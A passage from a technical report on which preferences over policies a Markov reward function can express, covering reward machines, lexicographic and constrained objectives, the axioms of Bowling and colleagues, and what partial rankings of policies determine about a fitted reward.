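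Ortner then extends the result to policies that differ in any number of states. A combination of two policies takes, in each state, the action of one or the other. Ortner proves that if some combination has a lower average reward than both policies, another has a higher average reward than both. For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and every action leads to the other state. In each state, one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1. A policy that gets 1 only in A and a policy that gets 1 only in B both average 0.5. One combination of them always gets 0, and another always gets 1.

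As stated, the theorem is too strong unless the two original policies tie. Make the two-state example slippery, so that each action leads to its usual state with probability 0.75 and to the other state with probability 0.25. With the rewards (0, −1, 0, 2), the long-run averages are:

| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| π₀₀ | 0 |
| π₀₁ | 1 |
| π₁₀ | −0.5 |
| π₁₁ | 1.25 |

The combination π₁₀ is worse than both π₀₀ and π₁₁. The only other combination, π₀₁, beats π₀₀ but not π₁₁. Ortner's proof shows that some other combination beats the worse of the two original policies, or both if they tie.

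The main consequence, that any combination of optimal policies is also optimal, follows from the case of a tie alone. Ortner (2005), in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, proves this consequence for all environments where every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. So under average reward, too, a designer can't make LR and RL the only optimal policies in such an environment.

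Without that condition, three policies can have the same average reward while the fourth has a different one. In an example by Ortner, one action keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1, and the other moves it to one of two states at random and gives a reward of 0. An agent that stays put in at least one state eventually remains there, so its average reward is 1. Only the policy that always moves at random has an average of 0. Because average reward does not depend on how long the agent takes to settle, it can meet the exact-tie criterion for a set of three acceptable policies, which no discounted reward can do.

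The XOR task, however, is impossible under average reward in every finite environment. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward. So if LR and RL both had higher average rewards than LL and RR, they would also have higher discounted returns when γ is close enough to 1, which the proof from advantages rules out.

### How often random tasks fail

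In 2021, Abel and colleagues estimated how many sets of acceptable policies a reward function can express in small environments. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets and tested each with their linear program, under both the exact-tie and the near-optimal criterion. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the acceptable policies differed.

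In nearly all cases, reward functions could express some of the sets but not all. More sets were expressible under the near-optimal criterion than under the exact-tie criterion. Most clearly, the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. To control this difference, the researchers picked one policy at random and built the others by flipping a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to change the first policy's action. They warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

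The test for collected actions explains the main trend. Suppose every policy reaches every state. If two acceptable policies differ in k states, the test requires all 2ᵏ combinations of their actions in those states to be acceptable, so a set of two policies passes if and only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 of the other 80 in a single state, so one pair in ten is expressible, whatever the transitions and discount factor. The share is 23 per cent with three states and 4 per cent with five. A set of three policies passes only if they agree in all states but one and each take a different action there. Of the 85,320 possible sets of three, 108 meet this condition, or about 0.13 per cent.

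In these three-action environments, the gap between the two criteria must come from sets of more than two policies. If a reward function puts two policies above all the others and they don't tie, some change to one of the second-best policy's actions must improve it, and the only better policy is the best one. The two policies therefore differ in a single state, and a reward function can also make them tie exactly.

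These shares describe sets drawn at random, which is not how people choose tasks. Two random policies in the standard environment differ in 2.7 of the four states on average, and nothing connects the choices in those states. A person who accepts several policies usually has a reason that connects them. If the reason is that certain choices don't matter, such as which of two equally good lifts a robot takes on each floor, then all combinations are acceptable and a Markov reward function can express the set. But people also want conventions, such as keeping to the same side in every corridor, which no Markov reward function can express. Random sampling can't show how often real tasks are of each kind, because that depends on what designers want.

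Abel and colleagues also designed one task by hand. In the grid with a goal and a fire, they made the agent slip sideways 35 per cent of the time and accepted only two policies, which both keep well clear of the fire. When the agent is next to the fire, these policies choose an action at right angles to it and rely on slipping to make progress. The linear program found a reward function that expresses this set. Over 50 runs with this reward function, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and on average settled on policies that differed slightly from the two acceptable ones.

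## What to change when the ordering is out of reach

When the linear program rules out an ordering, the designer can let the reward depend on more than the current state and action, use several rewards at once, or score policies by something other than expected return. Which of these helps depends on why the ordering failed.

None of them helps to order policies that differ only in states they never reach. Such policies tie under any objective that depends only on what happens when a policy runs, so the designer has to drop the comparison or change the environment.

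### Rewards that depend on history

Suppose three policies choose action a with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in one state and otherwise agree, so their visit counts are collinear. The agent visits that state exactly twice and earns a reward of 1 if it takes a on exactly one of the visits. A policy that takes a with probability p then earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.32, 0.5 and 0.18 for the three policies. The middle policy ranks first, which is impossible with a Markov reward.

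The designer can get the same result with a Markov reward by adding the first action to the state and rewarding the agent for taking b after a or a after b. In this enlarged environment, the visit counts contain terms in p² as well as p, because a policy takes a twice with probability p². The points now lie on a parabola instead of a line, and no line meets a parabola in three points, so reward functions can produce all six orders. If the agent makes k visits and the state records all its earlier choices, the return can be any polynomial in p of degree up to k, so the designer can put any k + 1 such policies in any order.

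Recording one action also solves the XOR problem, in which the delivery robot should keep to the same side in two corridors. Suppose every run passes through corridor x and then corridor y. Without a record, the visit counts of the four policies form a parallelogram, so only 8 of the 24 orders are possible. If the state in y records which side the robot kept to in x, each policy has its own combination of state and action in y. The designer can set the rewards for these four combinations separately, so all 24 orders are possible. A reward of 1 for repeating the recorded side favors the two policies that keep to the same side, as the designer wanted.

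This works only if the same run goes through both corridors. If the robot goes through x on some runs and y on others, no single run shows whether it makes the same choice in both. Each run's value then depends on only one of the two choices, so J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL) no matter how the reward uses history.

Designers often keep such records with a reward machine, a finite automaton that changes state as the agent acts and determines which reward function applies at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not been served yet. The machine only has to track whether a request is open. The environment's state and the machine's state together form a Markov state for the task, as *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains, so standard learning algorithms still apply.

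Adding a machine multiplies the environment's number of states by the machine's own, and a machine that remembers the last k actions needs |A|ᵏ states. If the designer can't write the machine down, the agent has to learn it from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes algorithms for this.

An agent that can see the record may also find a better policy than any the designer ranked. In the example with two visits, it can take a and then b, which always earns 1, twice as much as the 0.5 policy. More generally, the reward is Markov again in the enlarged environment, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The designer can rank a randomising policy above the others on the list, but can't make randomising the only optimal behaviour for an agent that sees the record.

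A reward machine from *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows the same thing for rock, paper, scissors. It gives a reward of 1, once, when the agent has taken all three actions. Among policies that choose with fixed probabilities, the one that chooses each action equally often earns the most, because it tends to finish soonest. With γ = 0.5, it earns 0.1 on average. But an agent that can see the machine's state earns 0.25 by taking the three actions in turn, a pattern an opponent could easily exploit.

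### Mixtures remain in the middle

No reward for histories can rank a mixture of two policies above both of them or below both. The probability of each history under the mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two policies. So if f assigns a value to each complete history, the expected value of f under the mixture is the same weighted average of its expected values under the two policies. It must lie between those two values, however complicated f is.

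A policy that tosses a coin at every visit and one that tosses it once at the start can have the same visit counts, so Markov rewards can't always give them different values. Rewards that depend on the history can. In the example with two visits, the policy that tosses a fair coin each time earns 0.5, while a mixture that tosses it once and then always takes a or always takes b earns 0, as does each of its components.

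If the agent makes the choice only once per run, the two ways of tossing are equivalent. A reward function can then only rank the policies with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in that order, in reverse order, or as tied, and adding memory doesn't change this.

### Thresholds on several rewards

A designer who wants to separate acceptable from unacceptable policies can use several Markov rewards, set a minimum expected return for each, and accept only the policies that meet every minimum. In the two-state example, suppose only π₀₁ and π₁₀ are acceptable. The visit counts for action 1, added over both states, are 0 for π₀₀, 1 for π₀₁, 1 for π₁₀ and 2 for π₁₁. One reward gives 1 for action 1 and has a minimum of 0.5, which rules out π₀₀. Another gives −1 for action 1 and has a minimum of −1.5, which rules out π₁₁. The idea comes from Miura, who solves a similar case with a discount factor of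 0.9.

Miura proves that rewards and minimums can separate the two sets if and only if no unacceptable policy's visit counts are a weighted average of the acceptable policies' visit counts. You never need more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, because each reward can define a plane that separates one of them from the acceptable policies.

This condition is much weaker than the one for a single reward, which also requires that no weighted average of unacceptable policies equal a weighted average of acceptable ones. The visit counts of deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, so these policies always satisfy the weaker condition if no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. Several rewards can therefore express any set of acceptable deterministic policies that does not depend on what policies do in states they never reach.

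With stochastic policies, thresholds can accept the 0.5 policy and reject the 0.2 and 0.9 policies. They can't accept those two and reject the 0.5 policy, because it meets any minimum that both of the others meet.

Thresholds sort policies into two classes without ranking them within each class. A common extension, the constrained Markov decision process, maximises one reward subject to minimums on the others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that this makes learning harder, because the best policy may have to randomise and the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent starts. With a single reward, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

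### Lexicographic rewards

Another way to use several rewards is to rank them by priority. A lexicographic objective compares policies by their expected return under the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. For example, safety may come first and speed second.

A lexicographic objective, which ranks policies by R₁ and breaks ties with R₂, adds no new orderings for a finite list of policies. Suppose the smallest non-zero gap between the policies' returns under R₁ is g, and the largest gap under R₂ is D. Then the single reward R₁ + εR₂ gives the same ranking as the lexicographic objective for any positive ε below g/D. So the XOR task and the collinear policies remain impossible with lexicographic rewards.

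No ε is small enough if the designer wants to rank all policies, including every stochastic one, because some pairs of policies have returns under R₁ that differ by arbitrarily little. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that a single Markov reward can't reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies if at least two of the rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other.

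A lexicographic objective also carries over from one environment to another. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the return but causes an accident with probability q. A penalty for accidents deters the agent only if it exceeds 1/q, which is 1,000 when q is 0.001. No fixed penalty is large enough for every q, but a rule that puts safety first works regardless of q. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

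Under an axiom called Safety First, any chance of one particular terrible outcome, however small, is worse than any gamble among safe outcomes. If the designer's preferences satisfy this axiom and are otherwise well behaved, two numbers are enough to compare policies. The policy with the higher probability of safety is better, and ordinary utility breaks ties.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a finite lexicographic problem has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. The proof assumes a discount below 1 in every dimension, so it does not cover their two-number safety objective, which leaves the probability of safety undiscounted. They propose no new learning algorithm and describe lexicographic optimisation as still challenging.

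### Functions of expected returns

A score can rank a mixture of policies above both of its components only if it is a non-linear function of expected returns. Suppose a robot has one parcel, and two households want it equally. One reward is 1 if household A gets the parcel, and the other is 1 if household B does. A max-min objective scores each policy by the lower of its two expected returns. Always choosing A or always choosing B scores 0, and tossing a fair coin scores 0.5.

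*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* considers rules that rank all policies by their expected returns under k Markov rewards R₁, …, Rₖ. Its main theorem on such rules shows that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. The paper compares this to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. So a single reward can reproduce the max-min ranking only if one of the rewards has the lowest expected return for every policy. For an objective that maximises one reward once another reaches a threshold, a single reward works only if the two rewards are equivalent or the threshold makes no real difference because every policy reaches it or none exceeds it.

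These results are about rankings of all policies. A designer who only needs to rank a short list may still find a single reward that agrees with a max-min objective on that list, and the linear program will find it if it exists. Such a reward always exists for three policies that are not collinear.

A single Markov reward can produce any ordering of a finite list of policies if the designer can apply any function f to its expected return. If the policies all have distinct visit counts, almost any choice of rewards gives them distinct returns, and f can then put those returns in any order. In the two-state example, a reward of 1 for action 1 and f(J) = −(J − 1)² put π₀₁ and π₁₀ in joint first place. But every other policy with a return of 1 ties with them, including the one that chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step.

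The exactly-once reward gave a policy a score of 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)². This score is also a function of the expected number of times the policy takes a, so both methods rank the three policies identically. The methods differ on the mixture that tosses a coin once and then always takes the same action. This mixture takes a once on average, so it comes joint first under the function of the expected return, but it comes last under the exactly-once reward.

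### How the alternatives compare

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of all the stationary policies that the other can. Five of the practical ones turn out to be incomparable, because each can produce a ranking that the other four cannot. Their effect on a finite list of policies is easier to describe:

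| Objective | How it scores a policy | New strict orders of a finite list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, where the reward can depend on a finite memory | Orders that depend on history, such as the same-side convention |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a logical formula, such as "never change sides" | Orders that depend on history, with each run counting only as a success or a failure |
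| Average reward | Long-run average reward per step | None, if the designer can also choose a discount factor close to 1 |
| Regularised reward | Expected discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities | Orders that favour or penalise randomness, but none for deterministic policies |
| Function of the expected return | f(J) for any function f | Every order of policies with distinct visit counts |

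For deterministic policies, regularised rewards allow no new orderings because the penalty depends only on which action the policy takes, so the designer could include it in the reward. Average reward allows no new strict orderings because discounted returns, suitably scaled, approach averages as γ approaches 1, but it can allow new ties. In one of the paper's examples, two policies differ only in the action they take in a state that they leave at once and never revisit. They tie under average reward, even though the same two actions have different values for policies that keep returning to that state.

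The researchers suspect that none of the most expressive objectives in the comparison is tractable to optimise in general, though these can express everything the practical ones can. Some of the equivalences also depend on unlimited precision. For example, a function of a run's total reward can express anything that a function of the whole run can, because the total can encode the run. If γ = 0.1 and an environment has nine transitions, each with a different digit from 0 to 8 as its reward, the decimal digits of the total record every step of the run in order. A computer that stores 16 digits would lose everything after the sixteenth step.

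Specialised learning algorithms exist for many objectives. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also outlines a general method for objectives that are differentiable functions of several expected returns. The method estimates each return, computes the gradient of the combined score and adjusts the policy in that direction. It does not apply directly to the max-min objective, which is not differentiable where the two returns are equal, but the paper suggests a smooth version.

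### Risk and possibility

A designer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing the other half, even though the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this preference with a concave utility function, such as the square root. The safe policy then has an expected utility of about 2.24, and the gamble about 1.66.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, then one's return is a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. So, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. The theorem includes sequences that are impossible in a given environment. If each run passes through a branching tree and never revisits a state, a Markov reward can produce any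 transformation of the return, but that reward may stop working if the environment changes.

History-based rewards solve this problem. The state records how much reward the agent has collected so far, and each new reward is the resulting increase in utility.

Penalising variance is harder. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the penalty per unit of variance is more than 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Enlarging the state, which they say solves the problem, lets a reward make this policy the best one but does not give the full ranking. A fair mixture of a certain 0 and a certain 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. With a penalty of 4 per unit of variance, the mixture scores −0.5, while the certain outcomes score 0 and 1. No reward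 for histories can rank a mixture below both of its components.

Some instructions are about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* calls these modal tasks and models them with rewards that depend on the environment's transition probabilities. For any set of transition probabilities, some ordinary Markov reward produces the same ranking, but no single ordinary reward works for every set unless the dependence makes no real difference. A designer who knows the environment can therefore list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise entering them. According to the paper, the drawback is that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without.

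### Which preferences a Markov reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues give a complete list of the conditions. They start from a designer's preferences over probability distributions on finite histories, and assume that the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when, from some time on, its distribution of histories is always preferable. The preferences must then satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

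- Completeness: for any two distributions A and B, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with any C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
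- Temporal γ-indifference: for each step t there is a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t).

To state the last axiom without assuming numerical utilities, Bowling and colleagues use mixtures. Write t·A for A with step t put in front. The designer must be indifferent between getting t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and getting t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise A. If u is the designer's utility function, this means that u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), which rearranges to

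u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

By the theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that the utility of an empty history is 0, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), and the designer ranks distributions by expected utility. The discount may vary from step to step, so the fixed γ used elsewhere in this report also requires γ(t) to be the same for every t.

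The first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on history. The reward for a step is then the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Computing this may require remembering everything that has happened, and the fifth axiom lets the designer do without that memory.

A ranking of a few policies breaks an axiom in the sense that no complete set of preferences can both agree with the ranking and satisfy all five. The failures match up as follows:

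| What the designer wants | What it breaks | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| To rank policies that differ only in unreached states | The assumption that policies matter only through their histories | An environment in which the agent may reach those states |
| The same side in both corridors, when one run uses both | Temporal γ-indifference | A record of the last side |
| The 0.5 policy above the 0.2 and 0.9 policies, with repeated visits | Temporal γ-indifference | A record of earlier actions |
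| A mixture above both of its components | Independence | A non-linear function of expected returns |
| The highest reward subject to a limit on average risk | Independence and continuity | A constrained objective |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity | A lexicographic objective or, for a finite list, a large enough penalty |

A mixture can't be better than both of its components. If A is at least as good as B, then by independence an even mixture of A with A is at least as good as an even mixture of B with A. The first mixture is just A, so A is at least as good as the second.

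Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint can break independence, using an example with four possible runs, LL, LR, RL and RR. The main reward is 1 for LL and RL and 0 for the others. A second reward is 1 for RR and −1 for the others, and its average must not be negative. An even mixture of RL and RR meets this constraint and LL does not, so the designer prefers the mixture. If each option is then combined half and half with RR, both meet the constraint. The one with LL now has an average main reward of 0.5 and the other only 0.25, so the designer's preference reverses.

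Continuity fails too. An even mixture of RL and RR is better than an even mixture of LR and RR, which in turn is better than LR, because LR violates the constraint. Adding any chance of LR to the best option violates the constraint as well, so no mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here, but RR meets the constraint.)

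### Are these rankings reasonable?

Breaking temporal γ-indifference is little reason to call a ranking irrational. A person who wants a robot to keep to the same side has a coherent aim, and the only problem is that the state leaves out something that matters. The real dispute is about rankings that break independence or continuity, which adding memory to the state cannot repair.

One response is that the designer should revise their preferences. Suppose a designer prefers a coin toss between two policies to either policy. The toss will still lead to one of them, which the designer thinks is worse than the toss. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* makes a conditional version of this argument. In an environment with finitely many possible runs, any ranking of distributions over runs that expected values can't produce must violate continuity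 or independence. If a designer's preferences ought to satisfy both, it is doubtful that more expressive objectives would help much.

Psychologists have found that people often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is distinct from the goals they pursue. That answers the objection that the axioms misdescribe behaviour, but it doesn't show that every reasonable goal satisfies them.

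The other response is that some of these rankings express legitimate aims. In the parcel example, only the coin toss gives both households an equal chance. Defenders of independence can answer that the history should then include the fair draw. If the robot draws lots in the environment and the state records the draw, drawing lots is no longer a mixture of the other two policies, and a reward can rank it first. This works in practice, but it weakens the axiom, since a designer could explain away almost any violation by adding detail to the histories.

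Doing the same for risk limits is harder. A rule that the chance of an accident must stay below 1 per cent applies to a policy as a whole, and no single run shows whether the policy obeys it. A regulator could reasonably choose such a rule, for example because it is easier to state and check than an exchange rate between accidents and profit. Oddly, though, adding a chance of some unrelated safe outcome can make an unacceptable option acceptable under the rule. A designer who finds that unreasonable should replace the limit with a fixed penalty for each accident, which an ordinary reward can express.

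Completeness is also controversial. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether values such as justice and mercy are always comparable, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without the axiom. The linear program accepts an incomplete ranking, but the reward function it finds still ranks or ties every pair of policies, so it can't represent two policies as incomparable.

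Which axioms goals should satisfy was still an open question in 2026. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, by David Abel and Mark Ho, treats rewards as a language and preferences over policies as its meaning. On this view, the axioms that connect rewards to preferences are choices that researchers can reconsider. The paper describes Bowling and colleagues' way of linking preferences over policies to preferences over histories as only one natural option.

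It also lists 11 languages for goals and rates eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward, including constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives. That rating is too generous for average reward, one of the eight. Average reward ignores anything that happens only at the beginning of an endless run, so it ties two policies that take different first actions and then behave identically from the same state. A discounted Markov reward can rank either one higher.

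## What a ranking of some policies settles about the rest

Bowling and colleagues' theorem is about complete preferences, but a designer usually ranks only a few policies. The designer then fits a reward function to that ranking and lets an agent search all policies for the one with the highest return. The fitted reward function also ranks policies that the designer never considered. Some of those comparisons follow from the designer's ranking, but others depend on which reward function the designer uses, since many fit the ranking.

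### The cone of fitting rewards

The reward functions that produce a given strict ranking form a cone, as in Cover's count of orders. The cone is convex because the sum of two such functions produces the same ranking, and it is open because a small enough change to the rewards leaves every gap between returns positive. Unless all the visit counts in the environment lie on one line, some reward functions in the cone place policies outside the ranking differently from others.

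For example, suppose the designer of the two-state example ranks π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₀₀. The rewards (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 0, 1) both produce this ranking, but the best policy is π₁₁ under the first and π₁₀, which the designer did not rank, under the second.

The linear program that maximises the smallest gap picks one point in the cone, here (−1, 1, −1, 1). This gives π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₀ and π₁₁ returns of −2, 0, 0 and 2. The designer didn't specify the tie between π₀₁ and π₁₀. It results from maximising the smallest gap, which favours equal gaps.

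### Forced positions

The dependence between the four policies' returns shows where π₁₀ can go:

J(π₁₀) = 2J(π₀₀) + 2J(π₁₁) − 3J(π₀₁)

Subtracting J(π₀₀) or J(π₁₁) from both sides gives

J(π₁₀) − J(π₀₀) = [J(π₀₀) − J(π₀₁)] + 2[J(π₁₁) − J(π₀₁)]

J(π₁₀) − J(π₁₁) = 2[J(π₀₀) − J(π₀₁)] + [J(π₁₁) − J(π₀₁)]

If π₀₁ ranks above both π₀₀ and π₁₁, every bracket on the right is negative, so π₁₀ comes last. If π₀₁ ranks below both, every bracket is positive and π₁₀ comes first.

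If π₀₁ ranks between π₀₀ and π₁₁, π₁₀ can take any of the four positions in the ranking. Suppose π₁₁ is better than π₀₀, and rescale the returns so that π₀₀ has 0 and π₁₁ has 1. If π₀₁ has a return of s, π₁₀ has 2 − 3s, which falls from 2 to −1 as s rises from 0 to 1, passing 1, s and 0 on the way. The last column of the table uses the earlier picture of a reward arrow turning in a plane, in which 132 of the 360 degrees produce π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₀₀.

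| Return of π₀₁ | Return of π₁₀ | Position of π₁₀ | Degrees, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1 to 2 | first | 29 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | second | 37 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 to 1/2 | third | 37 |
| 2/3 to 1 | −1 to 0 | last | 29 |

The position forced on an unranked policy can be the opposite of what the designer wants. Suppose the designer wants the agent to take the same action in both states, and ranks π₀₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₁ but leaves π₁₀ unranked. The three ranked policies are not collinear, so the linear program finds a reward function. But every reward function that fits this ranking puts π₁₀ first. If the values of π₀₀ and π₁₁ each exceed that of π₀₁ by at least m, the value of π₁₀ exceeds both of theirs by at least 3m. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will learn π₁₀, which takes different actions in the two states. The designer's full preferences are the XOR task, which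 no Markov reward function can express, but the designer can't tell this from the fit to three policies.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that having many fitting reward functions is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. When π₀₁ ranks last, they all have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which one the designer uses to train an agent, but the choice matters a great deal when π₀₁ is in the middle. Even when the fitting reward functions agree, they can all be wrong, as they would be for the designer who wanted the same action in both states.

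If some reward function fits a ranking, the ranking forces π′ above π exactly when F(π′) − F(π) is a weighted sum of the differences Dᵢ, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. Each Dᵢ is the visit counts F of one policy in the ranking minus those of the policy just below it. For example, the ranking π₀₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₁ forces π₁₀ above π₀₀, because F(π₁₀) − F(π₀₀) = D₁ + 3D₂. If the comparison π₀₀ > π₁₀ were added, no reward function could fit all the comparisons. The weights 1, 3 and 1 would prove this, because the three differences multiplied by those weights add up to zero.

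A policy whose visit counts lie outside the flat space spanned by the ranked policies can take any position, because the designer can change its return without changing theirs. A short ranking in a large environment therefore leaves most policies free to take any position. But it can still force comparisons between two unranked policies. If the designer of the three-room cleaning robot ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning nothing, then adding the attic must also improve on cleaning only the bedroom, only the kitchen, or both.

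A method from decision analysis separates the preferences that a partial ranking settles from those it leaves open. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) ask a decision maker to compare a few familiar alternatives, then keep every value function that agrees with the answers. They call a preference between two other alternatives "necessary" if it holds under all these functions and "possible" if it holds under at least one. They argue that picking a single function is either arbitrary or requires the decision maker to interpret its form, which most people find hard.

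*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) tests each pair of alternatives with two linear programs, and a designer can test pairs of policies the same way. The designer adds π′ > π to the ranking and checks whether the program is feasible, then does the same with π > π′. If only one is feasible, the original ranking forces that comparison. Greco and colleagues suggest showing the necessary preferences to the decision maker, who can then add to the original answers or object. A designer who saw that π₁₀ had to come first could object before training an agent.

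### When a successful fit is evidence

Every ranking of affinely independent policies has a reward function that fits it, so finding one is no evidence that the designer's preferences come from a reward function. With ten states and two actions, a designer could rank 11 such policies at random, and some reward function would still fit the ranking perfectly.

Finding a reward function that fits a designer's answers is informative only if the answers could have ruled one out. Suppose the designer answers N questions like "is this policy better than that one?", and the difference vectors are in general position in a space of D dimensions. The share of possible answer patterns that some reward function fits is the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most D − 1 heads. With ten states and two actions, D is 10. With 10 questions, every pattern has a reward function that fits it.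 With 20, half of them do, and with 40, only about one in 1,900 does. A reward function that fits 40 answers is therefore good evidence that the designer wasn't answering at random, though there may still be no reward function that fits all of the designer's preferences.

The VC dimension, a term from learning theory, is the largest number of questions for which every pattern of answers can fit, and here it is D. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) uses such measures of richness to study how much choice data it takes to recover a person's preferences. It also warns that a utility function can be unique in theory and still be impossible to recover from finite data. In some economic models, a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices and converge to the wrong function. Markov rewards in a finite environment avoid this problem, because comparing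 enough different pairs of stochastic policies shrinks the cone towards a single direction. Ranking a fixed finite list of policies without ties never shrinks it that far.

Choosing questions efficiently can remove the chance of failure. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for rewards that are weighted sums of n measurable outcomes, such as a trip's duration and cost. For each question, the procedure constructs two hypothetical trajectories to compare, and the answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The trajectories are chosen so that this plane passes through a central point of the region of weights that remain possible. The number of questions grows in proportion to n and to the logarithm of the required precision.

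The procedure never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. This has been listed as an advantage, but it means that some weights would fit even if the person answered at random. To find out whether a weighted sum can express the person's preferences, the designer has to ask some questions that the earlier answers already settle.

### Ranking all stochastic policies

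A ranking of every stochastic policy nearly determines the reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a theorem by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifting reward between possible next states without changing the average. Adding a constant to every reward is a case of potential shaping, with the same potential Φ in every state.

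Stochastic policies matter because they fill the polytope of visit counts, so a designer can compare policies that differ in any direction. If two reward functions differ by more than these changes, moving in some direction raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A small step in that direction from a policy that takes every action with positive probability gives a second policy, and the two reward functions rank this pair in opposite orders.

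Even a few comparisons with mixtures show the sizes of the gaps. In the two-state example, a designer who ranks π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₀₀ can compare π₀₁ with a mixture that picks π₁₁ with probability 1/3 and π₀₀ otherwise. The mixture has a return of 1/3 on the table's scale. If the designer prefers the mixture, s is below 1/3 and π₁₀ must come first. If the designer prefers π₀₁, π₁₀ must come below π₁₁.

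### Comparing responses one prompt at a time

Developers of language models often collect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The setting is a single-step environment in which prompts are states, responses are actions, and models are stochastic policies. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that a ranking of all stochastic policies determines the reward up to a single positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. They also prove that comparisons within prompts can't always identify the best model, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

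The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one. Two developers can agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so prefer different models. Because their comparisons within prompts are identical, no algorithm given only those comparisons can choose the model each developer prefers.

A common remedy is to infer the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which larger differences in reward produce more consistent choices. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when people disagree, choice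 frequencies can't even reliably identify which of two responses to a single prompt gives people more total benefit, except in a special linear case.

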